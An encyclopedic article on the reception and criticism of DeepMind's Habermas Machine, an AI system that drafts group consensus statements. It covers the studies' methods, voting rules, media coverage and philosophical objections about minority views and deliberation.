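# Reception and criticism of the Habermas Machine

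## What the Habermas Machine does and how it was first received

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that takes in the written opinions of a small group of people and produces a short text that the group as a whole might endorse, which its developers call a group statement. It runs on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker led the work, which the journal *Science* published in October 2024. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

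The Habermas Machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Its developers had citizens' assemblies in mind as one use. In these assemblies, residents chosen by lot learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have all used large citizens' assemblies in making national policy.

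### The 2022 predecessor

Bakker shares first authorship of the Science paper with Tessler and, according to MIT Sloan's faculty page, *Michiel Anton Bakker*, now combines an assistant professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a research post at DeepMind. Two years before the Science paper, Bakker had co-led a simpler version of the project. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on consensus statements that people had rated highly. Participants in groups of four or five each wrote an opinion on a question of British policy, and the model drafted 16 candidate statements. A second model, which had learned from people's ratings, estimated how strongly each participant would agree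 with each candidate. A formula from welfare economics then rolled those estimates into one score for the group:

W = ( (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the size of the group, and α sets how heavily the score penalises inequality between members. At α = 0 the score is the plain average. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the agreement of the least satisfied member, the standard economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. The candidate with the highest score went to the group.

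Participants preferred the model's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. When a group was initially split on a question, a statement won at least mild agreement from everyone about 41% of the time. Bakker and colleagues also tested the effect of silently withholding one or two members' opinions from the model. The excluded members agreed with the result less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the model's success came partly from responding to what the group had written, not only from blandly agreeable prose. The choice of α made no reliable difference to average or lowest agreement.

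In one example, which the team picked at random from the divided groups, three participants considered whether to lower speed limits on roads. Two were mostly content with the current limits, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The third wanted a reduction and cited pollution, tyre particles and road deaths. The model generated a statement that current limits were appropriate, with proposals for stricter enforcement near schools and for educating drivers about fuel and pollution. The statement included some of the third participant's reasons but not the reduction they wanted. Bakker and colleagues warned more generally that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

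### One round, step by step

The 2024 machine keeps the pair of models and adds a stage at which participants can object. A round covers one question and takes about 15 minutes. There are usually five participants, and each has five minutes to write an opinion in private. Opinions were limited to 200 words and averaged 65.

These opinions go to the generative model, a fine-tuned Chinchilla, which drafts 16 candidate group statements. The personalised reward model, a smaller Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, then uses each participant's opinion to score every candidate. The difference between two scores corresponds to the odds that the participant would prefer one candidate to the other, as in a Bradley–Terry model. Sorting the candidates by score gives a predicted ranking for each participant.

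The machine now holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots. The 2022 formula had to assume that one person's "5 out of 7" meant the same as another's, but rankings don't require that assumption. The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. If the results run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method measures each candidate's chain of victories by its weakest win and favours the candidate whose chain is strongest.

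Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because near-identical candidates do not split the vote under it, and 16 drafts from one model are likely to include near-duplicates. Suppose three members of a five-person group prefer a compromise and two prefer a one-sided statement. Of the three, two rank one wording of the compromise first and the third ranks another first. If only first choices count, the more popular wording ties 2–2 with the one-sided statement. When candidates are compared in pairs, both wordings beat the one-sided statement 3–2, and the more popular wording wins.

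The machine repeats the drafting and the simulated election to produce several winning statements, and participants see only these. They rate and rank the statements, and the Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from the participants' own rankings. Participants then write private critiques of the winner. The generative model receives these critiques along with the original opinions and the winning statement, and the drafting, predictions and voting are repeated. Finally, participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

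Across three sets, participants chose the revised statement 64 to 68% of the time. People tend to value what they have put work into, which could have explained this preference, so Tessler and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine generated some of the new statements without them. Groups still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, so the critique round seems to improve the text.

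Participants communicate only with the machine, not with one another. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which each party meets the mediator privately and the mediator then makes a proposal to all of them. Critics questioned whether such a process should be called "deliberation," and this became one of the main complaints against the machine.

The training used the same loop. People in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions, and their ratings and rankings were used to train the two models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Habermas Machine*, describes the generative model's training as three iterations, each with new participants, keeping only statements with an average quality score above 5 out of 7. Chinchilla dates from 2022, so the published results come from a model several generations behind current ones. Tessler and colleagues compared their system with a prompted Gemini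 1.5 Pro, a much newer model, and found evidence that the fine-tuned Chinchilla did better. They took this as a reason to expect better results from fine-tuning a larger model.

### The developers' case

Citizens' assemblies are expensive, time-consuming and small. Some members talk more than others, some may take extreme positions to gain leverage, and some say what they think others want to hear. Tessler and colleagues present the machine as a way around these problems and play down the idea that it mediates better than people do. They write that the "key translational opportunity" lies in deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable".

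The evidence that the machine is fast, fair and scalable is uneven. Its speed was measured directly, and it produced a statement in seconds while human mediators needed several minutes. Its fairness is partly a matter of design, since every predicted ballot counts equally, but this helps little if the reward model predicts some people's ballots less accurately than others'. The claim that hundreds could take part is a projection based on newer models' ability to take in a thousand opinions at once. No group in the experiments had more than five people giving opinions.

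Bakker presented the argument to other audiences in 2025. The abstract of an April talk at Harvard, Harvard EconCS's *The Habermas Machine* (2025), again contrasts the system with traditional methods that are slow, hard to scale and often poor at representing diverse perspectives equitably. Another talk abstract, from the Kellogg School of Management, connects the project to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI that respects many sets of human values instead of imposing one, and to Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system.

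Some accounts of the work overstated the experimental results. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, which covered a presentation by Bakker and Tessler, said the design "ensures" that the final consensus includes all viewpoints. The experiments showed only that the machine tended, on average, to give minority opinions at least proportionate weight.

### The contest with human mediators

The most quoted result in the Science paper is that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The experiment used 75 groups of six. In each group the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator, gave that person instructions on writing a good group statement, and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. These bonuses could raise a mediator's pay by roughly half. In each round the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine,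 and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

The result is solid but modest, since amateurs with a few minutes' work still beat the machine more than 40% of the time. Tessler and colleagues call the human mediators "nonprofessional", and the experiment did not test the machine against professionals.

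The experiment also left out the critique round, so it compared first drafts. Much of a mediator's skill presumably lies in hearing objections and trying again, but neither the human mediators nor the machine received critiques here. Elsewhere in the study, people liked the machine's revised statements best. The experiment therefore does not show whether the machine or the human mediators would do better over a full process.

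Another worry is that the machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words to the humans' 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. Tessler and colleagues had tried over several pilots to get the humans to write more. When they controlled for length statistically, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more, so length does not explain the whole gap.

A panel of 155 outside raters also judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority view, and less like one writer's personal opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising. In an exploratory analysis, participants' views converged similarly when the human mediator won a round, which suggests that the private exchange may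 matter more than whether a person or the machine writes the statements.

### What the press made of it

Some of the overstatement in the coverage comes from the paper's own abstract, which reports that 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them "more informative, clear, and unbiased". That figure is the total for the whole project, and only 439 people took part in the comparison with human mediators. The ratings for clarity and informativeness came from the outside panel, which found no difference in fairness of summary. Science's short summary of the paper went further than the abstract and raised the prospect of uniting deeply divided groups.

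MIT Technology Review's report, *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*, was among the more careful. It quoted Tessler on the machine's inability to check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion. It also sought an outside view from Joongi Shin of Aalto University, whose work on consensus-building chatbots the Science paper cites. Shin was concerned that people who see the summaries but not what went into them have no way to judge them, and that this could cause ethical problems.

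The report added that DeepMind had not explicitly told participants in the contest with human mediators that an AI would write some of the statements, although the consent form mentioned algorithms. This was arguably a strength of the experiment, because it limited the effect of any prejudice for or against AI. It also means that the 56% figure does not show how people would react to a statement they knew came from a machine. The report wrongly described participants as "discussing their views within groups".

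Other outlets were more favourable. Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* credited the machine with an "uncanny knack" in "culture war clashes", though the researchers had screened their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. The headline of Madhyamam's *AI tool facilitates consensus in public policy debates, outperforming human mediators* did not mention that the mediators were amateurs. The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), an interview with the co-author Christopher Summerfield of Oxford, also left this out when it opened by telling listeners that the tool summarises a group's opinion more effectively than humans can. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a newsletter for health communicators, presented the finding as a practical lesson, although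 no one had yet used the machine to settle a real dispute.

Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing representatives by lot, ran the oddest headline, *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024). It drew on the prestige of that month's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two DeepMind scientists for predicting the structures of proteins, work that has nothing to do with mediation. The first commenter linked to a hostile essay by the writer Rob Horning and called it "appropriately scathing".

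Philip Ball was the sceptic among the journalists. Ball's *Critical mass* column in The New European discussed the DeepMind paper alongside two other studies from Science, one on what citizens of different countries mean by democracy and one on reducing hostility between parties. Ball did not dispute the findings, but objected that all three studies looked at individuals, while the threats to democracy come from elsewhere. The column quoted the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik on the need for equal attention to institutions, electoral rules and elites. Ball also doubted that information technology would heal a polarisation it had done so much to worsen. These are fair objections to the claim that the machine will rescue democracy, but they have less force against the narrower claim that it can help a group of willing people write something they all accept.

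Habermas also objected, telling the Süddeutsche Zeitung in April 2025 that the developers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to a blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). DeepMind responded with an assurance about its use of the name. In later writing, the developers still call the system the Habermas Machine.

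### The disputes and the developers' longer answer

Scholars responded later than reporters and were more critical. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post for computer scientists, accepted the statistics and argued that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examined the idea of democracy that DeepMind had built into the design. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, was blunter and treated the machine as an example of using technology to try to fix a political problem.

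Critics raise three main questions. They ask whether a text designed for broad approval hides differences of opinion and leaves out minority views, as the speed-limit example suggests it might. They also ask whether people who never talk to each other have deliberated, and whether a real assembly could trust the results and the public could accept them as legitimate, when the closest test so far was an online exercise with 200 people.

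The developers addressed much of this at length in a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), which they presented at a workshop at Columbia University on 10 and 11 April 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it that August, and a preprint version appeared in January 2026. They frame the paper around the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote, for instance, gives everyone an equal say without much deliberation, while a citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation to only a few. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask how far AI mediation could ease that conflict, and they concede that doing so will take further empirical, technical and theoretical work. They consider only a mediator that turns opinions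 into statements, and leave gathering opinions and running live conversation to other people or systems.

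## Does it flatten opinion or lose minority views?

Critics who say the Habermas Machine smooths over disagreement may mean that people's opinions become more alike over a session, or that the group statement leaves out what the minority thinks. Either can happen without the other. The members of a group might keep all their differences and still approve a statement that ignores what two of them think, while a statement that represents everyone fairly might lead them all to the same view.

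Davis's *AI mediator tool could help reduce 'culture war' divisions, say developers* (2024), a Guardian news story that the Taipei Times also ran, includes remarks by Melanie Garson, who works on conflict resolution at University College London. Garson objected that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement and yet be disproportionately affected by the result. The arithmetic supports this, because if a group makes up 1% of the population, five people drawn at random will include none of its members about 95% of the time.

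The GovLab reported that two of the developers, Bakker and Tessler, acknowledged at a talk in February 2025 that the machine could put majority opinions first and subtly marginalise minorities. They added that this could be hard to detect if the ranking process is opaque. According to the Communications of the ACM post, people who take the machine for neutral may look less critically at what it writes, which would make it a "consensus machine".

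### How far opinions converged

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues used these ratings to calculate group agreement, the percentage of the group on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group that splits 80–20 scores 60. In the three main cohorts, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average.

A rise of 8 points is small, equal to about one net switch in every five groups, or one person in 25. When one person's switch takes a group of five from 3–2 to 4–1, the group's score rises 40 points, from 20 to 60.

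Another change in the same data looks much larger, as the share of first-cohort groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The two results are compatible, because many groups need only one person to move to become unanimous. If every newly unanimous group had started at 4–1, they alone would have added about 6 points to the cohort's average. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters giving way, and these are the people critics worry about most. However, "unanimous" here means only that everyone was on the same side, so someone who somewhat agrees counts the same as someone who strongly agrees.

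Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people would converge just from seeing what the others thought. They recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement within these groups fell by half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. These groups also skipped the critique round, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the group statement. But views did converge without critiques when a human mediator won a round, so something about working on a shared text does seem to bring people's views closer together.

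Participants' own reports are harder to interpret. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they picked the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people must have reported no change of mind and still preferred the group's words to their own. The survey doesn't settle whether this is flattening, as a critic could argue, or whether people chose the statement because it was better written and included their view along with other people's, as a defender could reply.

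Opinion also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. About 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues fairly take this as a sign that minority positions could flourish too, but the asymmetry is stronger than it looks, because a majority has more members to lose. If people switched sides at random, minorities would gain more often than majorities.

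Repetition could explain the movement towards the majority, since participants judged several statements, many of which might have leaned the majority's way. But Tessler and colleagues found no relationship between the share of majority-leaning statements a group saw and its movement towards the majority. They conclude that people were moved by the content of the statements rather than by mere exposure to the majority's view. This does little to address critics' fear that an agreeable text can persuade people.

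Still, one net switch per 25 people is far from uniformity. The second survey came right after the session, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted or how using such a system every month would affect people.

### How much of the minority reaches the text

Christopher Summerfield told the Guardian that the machine broadly respects the majority while trying to write something that "doesn't make the minority feel deeply disenfranchised". The Science paper makes the stronger claim that minorities influence the statements at least in proportion to their numbers.

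The claim depends on a way of measuring text. Tessler and colleagues ran every opinion and every group statement through a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they also encoded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no. The line between those two points is an axis, and where a text falls along it is its position score. They then modelled the score of a group statement as a weighted average of its members' scores:

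s = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

Here s is the statement's score, pᵢ is the score of person i's opinion, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The minority weight is the sum of the weights of everyone on the smaller side. Suppose three members score 0.8 and two score 0.2. A statement scoring 0.56 gives the two a combined weight of 0.4, equal to their share of the group, while a statement scoring 0.8 gives them a weight of 0. The team estimated the actual weights by regression across many groups. They ran a separate regression for each kind of split and then averaged the results.

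Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The standard error on the 0.36 is 0.03, so the extra weight is probably real but could be slight. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

Participants preferred the revised statements by about two to one, which gives this some support. Minorities were less than a third of the participants, so many people in the majority must have preferred the version that conceded more to the minority.

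Position scores correlate with the positions people stated in the survey at r = 0.64, so they account for about 41% of the variation. That is good enough to detect a tendency over hundreds of rounds, but the scores are poor evidence that any particular statement treated its minority fairly.

A deeper problem is that the axis measures only which way a text leans, not what it contains. A vague statement that both sides have a point would probably score near the middle, and so count as a good compromise, even if it included none of the minority's reasons. Conversely, a text like the 2022 speed-limit statement, which included some of the dissenter's reasons but not the reduction, could score as a win for the majority. In the follow-up paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a related reason: common ground often involves a new framing that no mixture of the original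 opinions would produce.

The outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in including the minority view. This doesn't contradict the embedding result, because the raters judged only first drafts, which gave the minority no more than proportional weight. Their ratings therefore don't apply to the revised statements, where the case that the machine protects minorities is strongest.

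Even a perfect measure of proportional weight would not answer Garson's objection, which was about how much people have at stake rather than how many of them there are. Under a proportional standard, a 2% minority that stands to lose its homes would be entitled to 2% of the statement. Participants rated the importance of each question in the surveys, but the machine works from their written opinions and critiques and gives every predicted ballot the same weight.

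### Majority rule inside the machine

Averages also hide what can happen in a single group, and here the voting rule matters. Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the machine has three candidate statements:

- A: keep the voting age at 18.
- B: keep it at 18 for general elections and lower it to 16 for local ones.
- C: lower it to 16 for all elections.

In a group of five, three members might rank three statements A, B, C, while the other two rank them C, B, A. Under the Schulze method, A beats both B and C by 3–2, so it wins, even though two members like it least and B was available as a compromise. Any statement that three of five members rank first will win, however much the other two dislike it, because those three votes decide every pairwise comparison in its favor.

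The election gives a minority no protection against a majority that agrees on its favourite statement. In a group of five, three people who agree about the voting age may still disagree about wording, and then the other two can tip the result. Otherwise, protection has to come from the critiques and from the drafting, if the model produces no harshly one-sided candidate statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the 2024 system had no mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse or representative, apart from a check that the model did not offer exactly the same one more than once.

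Their reply is that the voting rule is a lever, and a designer who wants to amplify minority voices can change it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a specific change. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and object that the minority's influence in the DeepMind results holds only on average. They want a guarantee for every group, and they take it from an idea called the proportional veto core. A coalition T out of n voters can block a statement if all its members prefer some set S of other statements, and S is a large enough share of the alternatives:

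share of alternatives in S > 1 − |T|/n

In the voting-age example, the two dissenters are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They both prefer B and C, two thirds of the statements, to A, so they can block A. The majority can block C in the same way, which leaves only B. With 16 candidates and five people, each person could in effect strike out the three statements they like least, which would always leave at least one.

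Chooi and colleagues also argue that the Schulze method's main selling point, its handling of near-identical candidates, can hurt minorities. In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, even though it was only one of 100 drafts. Under the proportional veto, a small minority could block it.

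Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules in simulated elections on six American political topics. A language model, GPT-5-mini, played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule was then used to pick a winner from a sample of 20 statements, based on the rankings of 20 sampled voters. The winner's score was roughly the share of voters one would have to ignore before no coalition could block it, so lower is better. On abortion, the Schulze method averaged 0.011, against 0.001 for a veto-based rule, 0.061 for a statement picked at random and 0.087 for counting first choices only. On the other five topics, the Schulze method averaged 0.003 to 0.004.

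The Schulze method was consistently worse than the veto rule, often by a factor of ten or more, but its failures were small in absolute terms. This makes the theoretical objection seem less urgent, although the voters were simulated and groups of five can split more sharply than samples of 20.

A better voting rule can only select from the available drafts. In the 2022 project, changing the scoring formula made no reliable difference, even to the least satisfied member. Chooi and colleagues also found signs of a problem in the drafting itself. When GPT wrote its own common-ground statement on abortion from a sample of 20 opinions, it did well for a mixed population, scoring 0.006 (lower is better). For an all-conservative population it scored 0.231, worse than picking one of the voters' statements at random.

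Two other projects work on the drafting directly. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, observe that the Habermas Machine applies fairness only after the statements are written. Their method applies it during writing, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language model stands in for each participant, and its probabilities for the next token serve as that participant's preferences. The method searches for the statement whose lowest score from any participant is as high as possible. It produced a better result for the worst-off participant than the Habermas Machine did, although these participants, too, were models. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that keeps the Schulze method but lets an AI agent acting for each user add a candidate statement when it judges that an important position is missing. This lets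 a minority's statement onto the ballot, though three out of five participants can still outvote it.

The developers also reply that a group statement need not hide disagreement. In the Science paper, they suggest that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". The follow-up ties this to common ground, meaning what participants accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they personally believe it. A statement could take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the next meeting's agenda. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement.

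This is a good answer to the charge that any such tool must flatten opinion, but a weaker defence of the machine DeepMind tested. That machine was trained on people's endorsements and, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe it, wrote statements of shared values in the form "We believe". People might well endorse an accurate record of their disagreement just as strongly, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

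### Later tests of AI summaries

Since 2024, the most direct evidence on how language models handle minority opinions has come from studies of ordinary summarising, which doesn't include the Habermas Machine's election or critique steps. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on ten questions, each with written opinions from 300 Americans. Another 4,500 participants wrote their own opinions and then judged how well a summary represented them. The researchers used these judgements to train a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captures a given opinion.

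For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than the other writers. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the more open question about AI. The researchers attribute the larger gap to having few minority responses on tariffs, which is a version of Garson's point.

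They then defined minorities a second way, using text embeddings to find the opinions with the most unusual content. For most models the gap appeared again, averaging 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they drew groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result. The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people, but summaries served both groups worse. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly and held fairly common views, while those with the rarest arguments (one person thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race) usually didn't know they were unusual.

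A gap of 0.08 is notable on this scale, where the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.07. But the scoring model's agreement with human judges was moderate, with a correlation of about 0.48, and the summarisers, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer the strongest available. The result also doesn't directly apply to the Habermas Machine, whose critique round is meant to catch such omissions. It does suggest that a general-purpose model without such a correction will tend to underrepresent minority views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for using AI to widen deliberation but still describes preserving minority perspectives in large summaries as a challenge.

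### Larger groups

DeepMind measured effects on minorities only in groups of up to five, where a minority is one or two people and each can write a critique that makes up a good part of the model's input. With a thousand participants, a very short statement may be the easiest way to win broad approval. Tessler, Evans and colleagues admit that scaling up the same procedure might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They add that it is already difficult to check such a statement against a thousand opinions, even just to find out whether the model invented some of them.

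They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Each step would stay close to the group size the machine has already handled, and participants could inspect the statements at every level.

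Working in stages creates a problem familiar from electoral systems. If each table counts as one voter at the next level and a bare majority prevails each time, a position can win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes such an extreme result very unlikely, but it doesn't help a small, scattered minority. Ten people out of the thousand would probably sit at nine or ten different tables, nearly always alone, and their views would have to be kept through three rounds of merging to reach the final text. If those views did drop out, readers could at least see where from the table and cluster statements.

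## Is it deliberation if participants never talk to each other?

Several critics argue that using the Habermas Machine isn't deliberation, because participants submit written opinions and never talk to each other. They would object even if a group statement included every minority view. The name made the complaint sharper, because Habermas spent much of his career studying what happens when people argue with one another.

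### What Habermas meant, and why the name drew objections

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas distinguished strategic action from communicative action. In strategic action, a person wants a particular result and treats others as means or obstacles. In communicative action, people want to understand each other, so they have to give reasons and be open to other people's. Suppose a resident tells a public meeting that the council should lower the speed limit outside a school. A neighbour can ask whether lower limits prevent accidents, whether the council has any business deciding, or whether the resident just wants a quieter street. Habermas held that anyone who makes such a claim in good faith takes on a duty to answer such challenges, and that an agreement has authority when people were free to object and the reasons held up.

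The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes how Habermas, in his early essays, opposed what he called decisionism, the view that political values are brute facts about people, which leaders can only choose between or add up. On that view, argument could never change what people want. A machine that predicts people's preferences and holds an election based on them looks, at first sight, rather like what he was criticising.

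Palomo Hernández argues that the developers' one-sentence explanation of the name misunderstands Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who argue must be open to agreement, but their argument hasn't failed if they still disagree at the end. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. He held that a good procedure gives its result only a presumption of rationality, which later argument can overturn.

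This reading is a little harsh on the developers, whose sentence was about ideal conditions. Habermas held that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion, so agreement has a place in his theory, but it matters because of the discussion behind it. If people approve a text without that discussion, their approval is weaker evidence that the text is right.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) makes a similar point about consensus and credits it to the philosopher Alessandro Volpe, but the wording almost exactly matches a passage in Oleart and Palomo Hernández. The abstract of Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) is milder than either passage. It accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but warns that an artificial generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the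 kind of rationality the system assumes. Volpe presents these problems as practical as well as theoretical, because they affect how far people will keep reasoning for themselves.

Habermas's own objection is known mostly through summaries. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) says that DeepMind used his name without his approval or involvement. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"*, DeepMind gave an assurance that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. The post doesn't say which part of his theory he thought the researchers had misunderstood. Habermas died in March 2026 at the age of 96 (Pensky, *Jürgen Habermas*, 2026), so the details of his objection are left to his interpreters.

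### The work that friction does

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues most directly that people who never talk to each other are not deliberating. In a Communications of the ACM post, Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who develop a policy by interacting only with the machine, and argues that nobody could reasonably call this deliberation, however many of them approve the result.

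The developers see an advantage in avoiding the awkward side of meetings, but Sætra replies that much of the democratic work happens there. If someone at the meeting about the speed limit gets angry, the others may learn that a car once hit that person's child. A short written opinion might leave this out, and a group statement that merges five opinions almost certainly would. People who disagree in person also have to acknowledge each other, and Sætra considers mutual respect and acknowledgement a better test of deliberation than support for a machine's text.

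Sætra's other complaint is that Tessler and colleagues measured how strongly people endorsed the statements and how far their positions moved, but not how their attitudes to one another changed. Two groups that approved the same statement with equal enthusiasm would score the same on the study's main measures, even if members of one group had come to respect their opponents and members of the other still despised them.

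Melanie Garson, the conflict-resolution specialist who worried about small minorities, similarly said in the Guardian that the machine gives participants no chance to explain their feelings, and so to develop empathy with people who disagree with them. This matters most where people must keep living together. Neighbours who settle one road scheme will probably argue about the next, and an agreed statement won't make that argument easier if they still distrust each other.

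Sætra and Garson have identified a gap in the evidence, but they haven't shown that the machine does worse than a conversation. Talking can also destroy respect, as it does in some public meetings, and Sætra says only that physical presence "might" be essential. The DeepMind experiments can't settle the matter because none included a comparison group whose members discussed the question with each other.

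### The values in the design

Palomo Hernández argues that one belief about democracy behind the machine's design is that deliberation ought to end in agreement. The machine can't end a session by reporting that the parties can't be reconciled, because the Schulze method picks a winner even when nobody likes any of the drafts much. Palomo Hernández concludes that the design makes agreement necessary, so a session without it counts as a failure.

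That goes too far, because participants can rate the winning statement poorly, and in about a third of rounds they preferred their own original opinion to the final group statement. But the machine always ends with a group statement, whereas a human mediator can tell the parties that they are wasting their time.

Palomo Hernández also applies two requirements from Habermas's account of public debate. Fallibility means people can always reopen a result, and reflexivity means they can challenge anything, including the topic and the procedure. Palomo Hernández thinks the machine fails on fallibility because it treats the final statement as settled. Whether the statement is settled depends more on the institution than on the software, since an assembly could treat it as a draft and vote it down.

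The reflexivity complaint fits the experiments better. A language model generated the questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed questions likely to cause offence. The examples ranged from whether horoscopes are good for people to whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" corporate taxes. Palomo Hernández points out that "further" can suggest these taxes have already risen a lot. Participants had no say in this process. However, Palomo Hernández acknowledges that choosing the questions isn't really part of the machine, and that a group could set its own. Palomo Hernández also accepts that many of the article's criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation. For instance, the organisers of a citizens' assembly usually decide the topic before the members arrive.

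Another objection is that participants write and rate alone. Palomo Hernández argues that any change of mind therefore comes from an algorithm's prediction of what they will find acceptable, not from an exchange of arguments. This underrates the statements, which can carry reasons from one participant to another. The 2022 speed-limit statement, for example, included the dissenter's concern about pollution. If another participant had changed their mind after reading it, they would have been responding to a person's reason.

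Participants couldn't reply to each other. They couldn't ask the dissenter how much pollution a lower limit would prevent, and the dissenter couldn't respond to doubts about it. The critique round lets people object, but their objections go to the machine. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots don't qualify as communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users type but don't reflect on their own commitments and revise them. So each participant's only partner in the exchange is a program that can redraft a statement but can't commit to it.

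Palomo Hernández's last point is about the division of labour. Participants act on only four occasions, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements. Palomo Hernández draws on Matteo Pasquinelli, a theorist of technology who argues that automation copies the way factories split complex work into small, cheap tasks. Here people keep the simple tasks, while the machine weighs their opinions against each other and looks for wording that reconciles them. Citizens in an ordinary assembly would have to do that themselves.

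This is the most damaging part of the analysis because it would apply whatever DeepMind had named the system. If deliberation is valuable partly because people get better at it, automating the difficult part takes away their practice. It is harder to say whether people lose anything as a result. Palomo Hernández worked from DeepMind's published descriptions and recommends that later research interview the designers and study the machine in use.

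### The developers' reply

Tessler, Evans and colleagues agree that participants don't interact, but defend that choice by pointing to its advantages. People who write privately may be more candid because they don't have to worry about how they look to the group. The process doesn't need to reveal who holds which view, and the machine won't judge anyone for an unpopular one.

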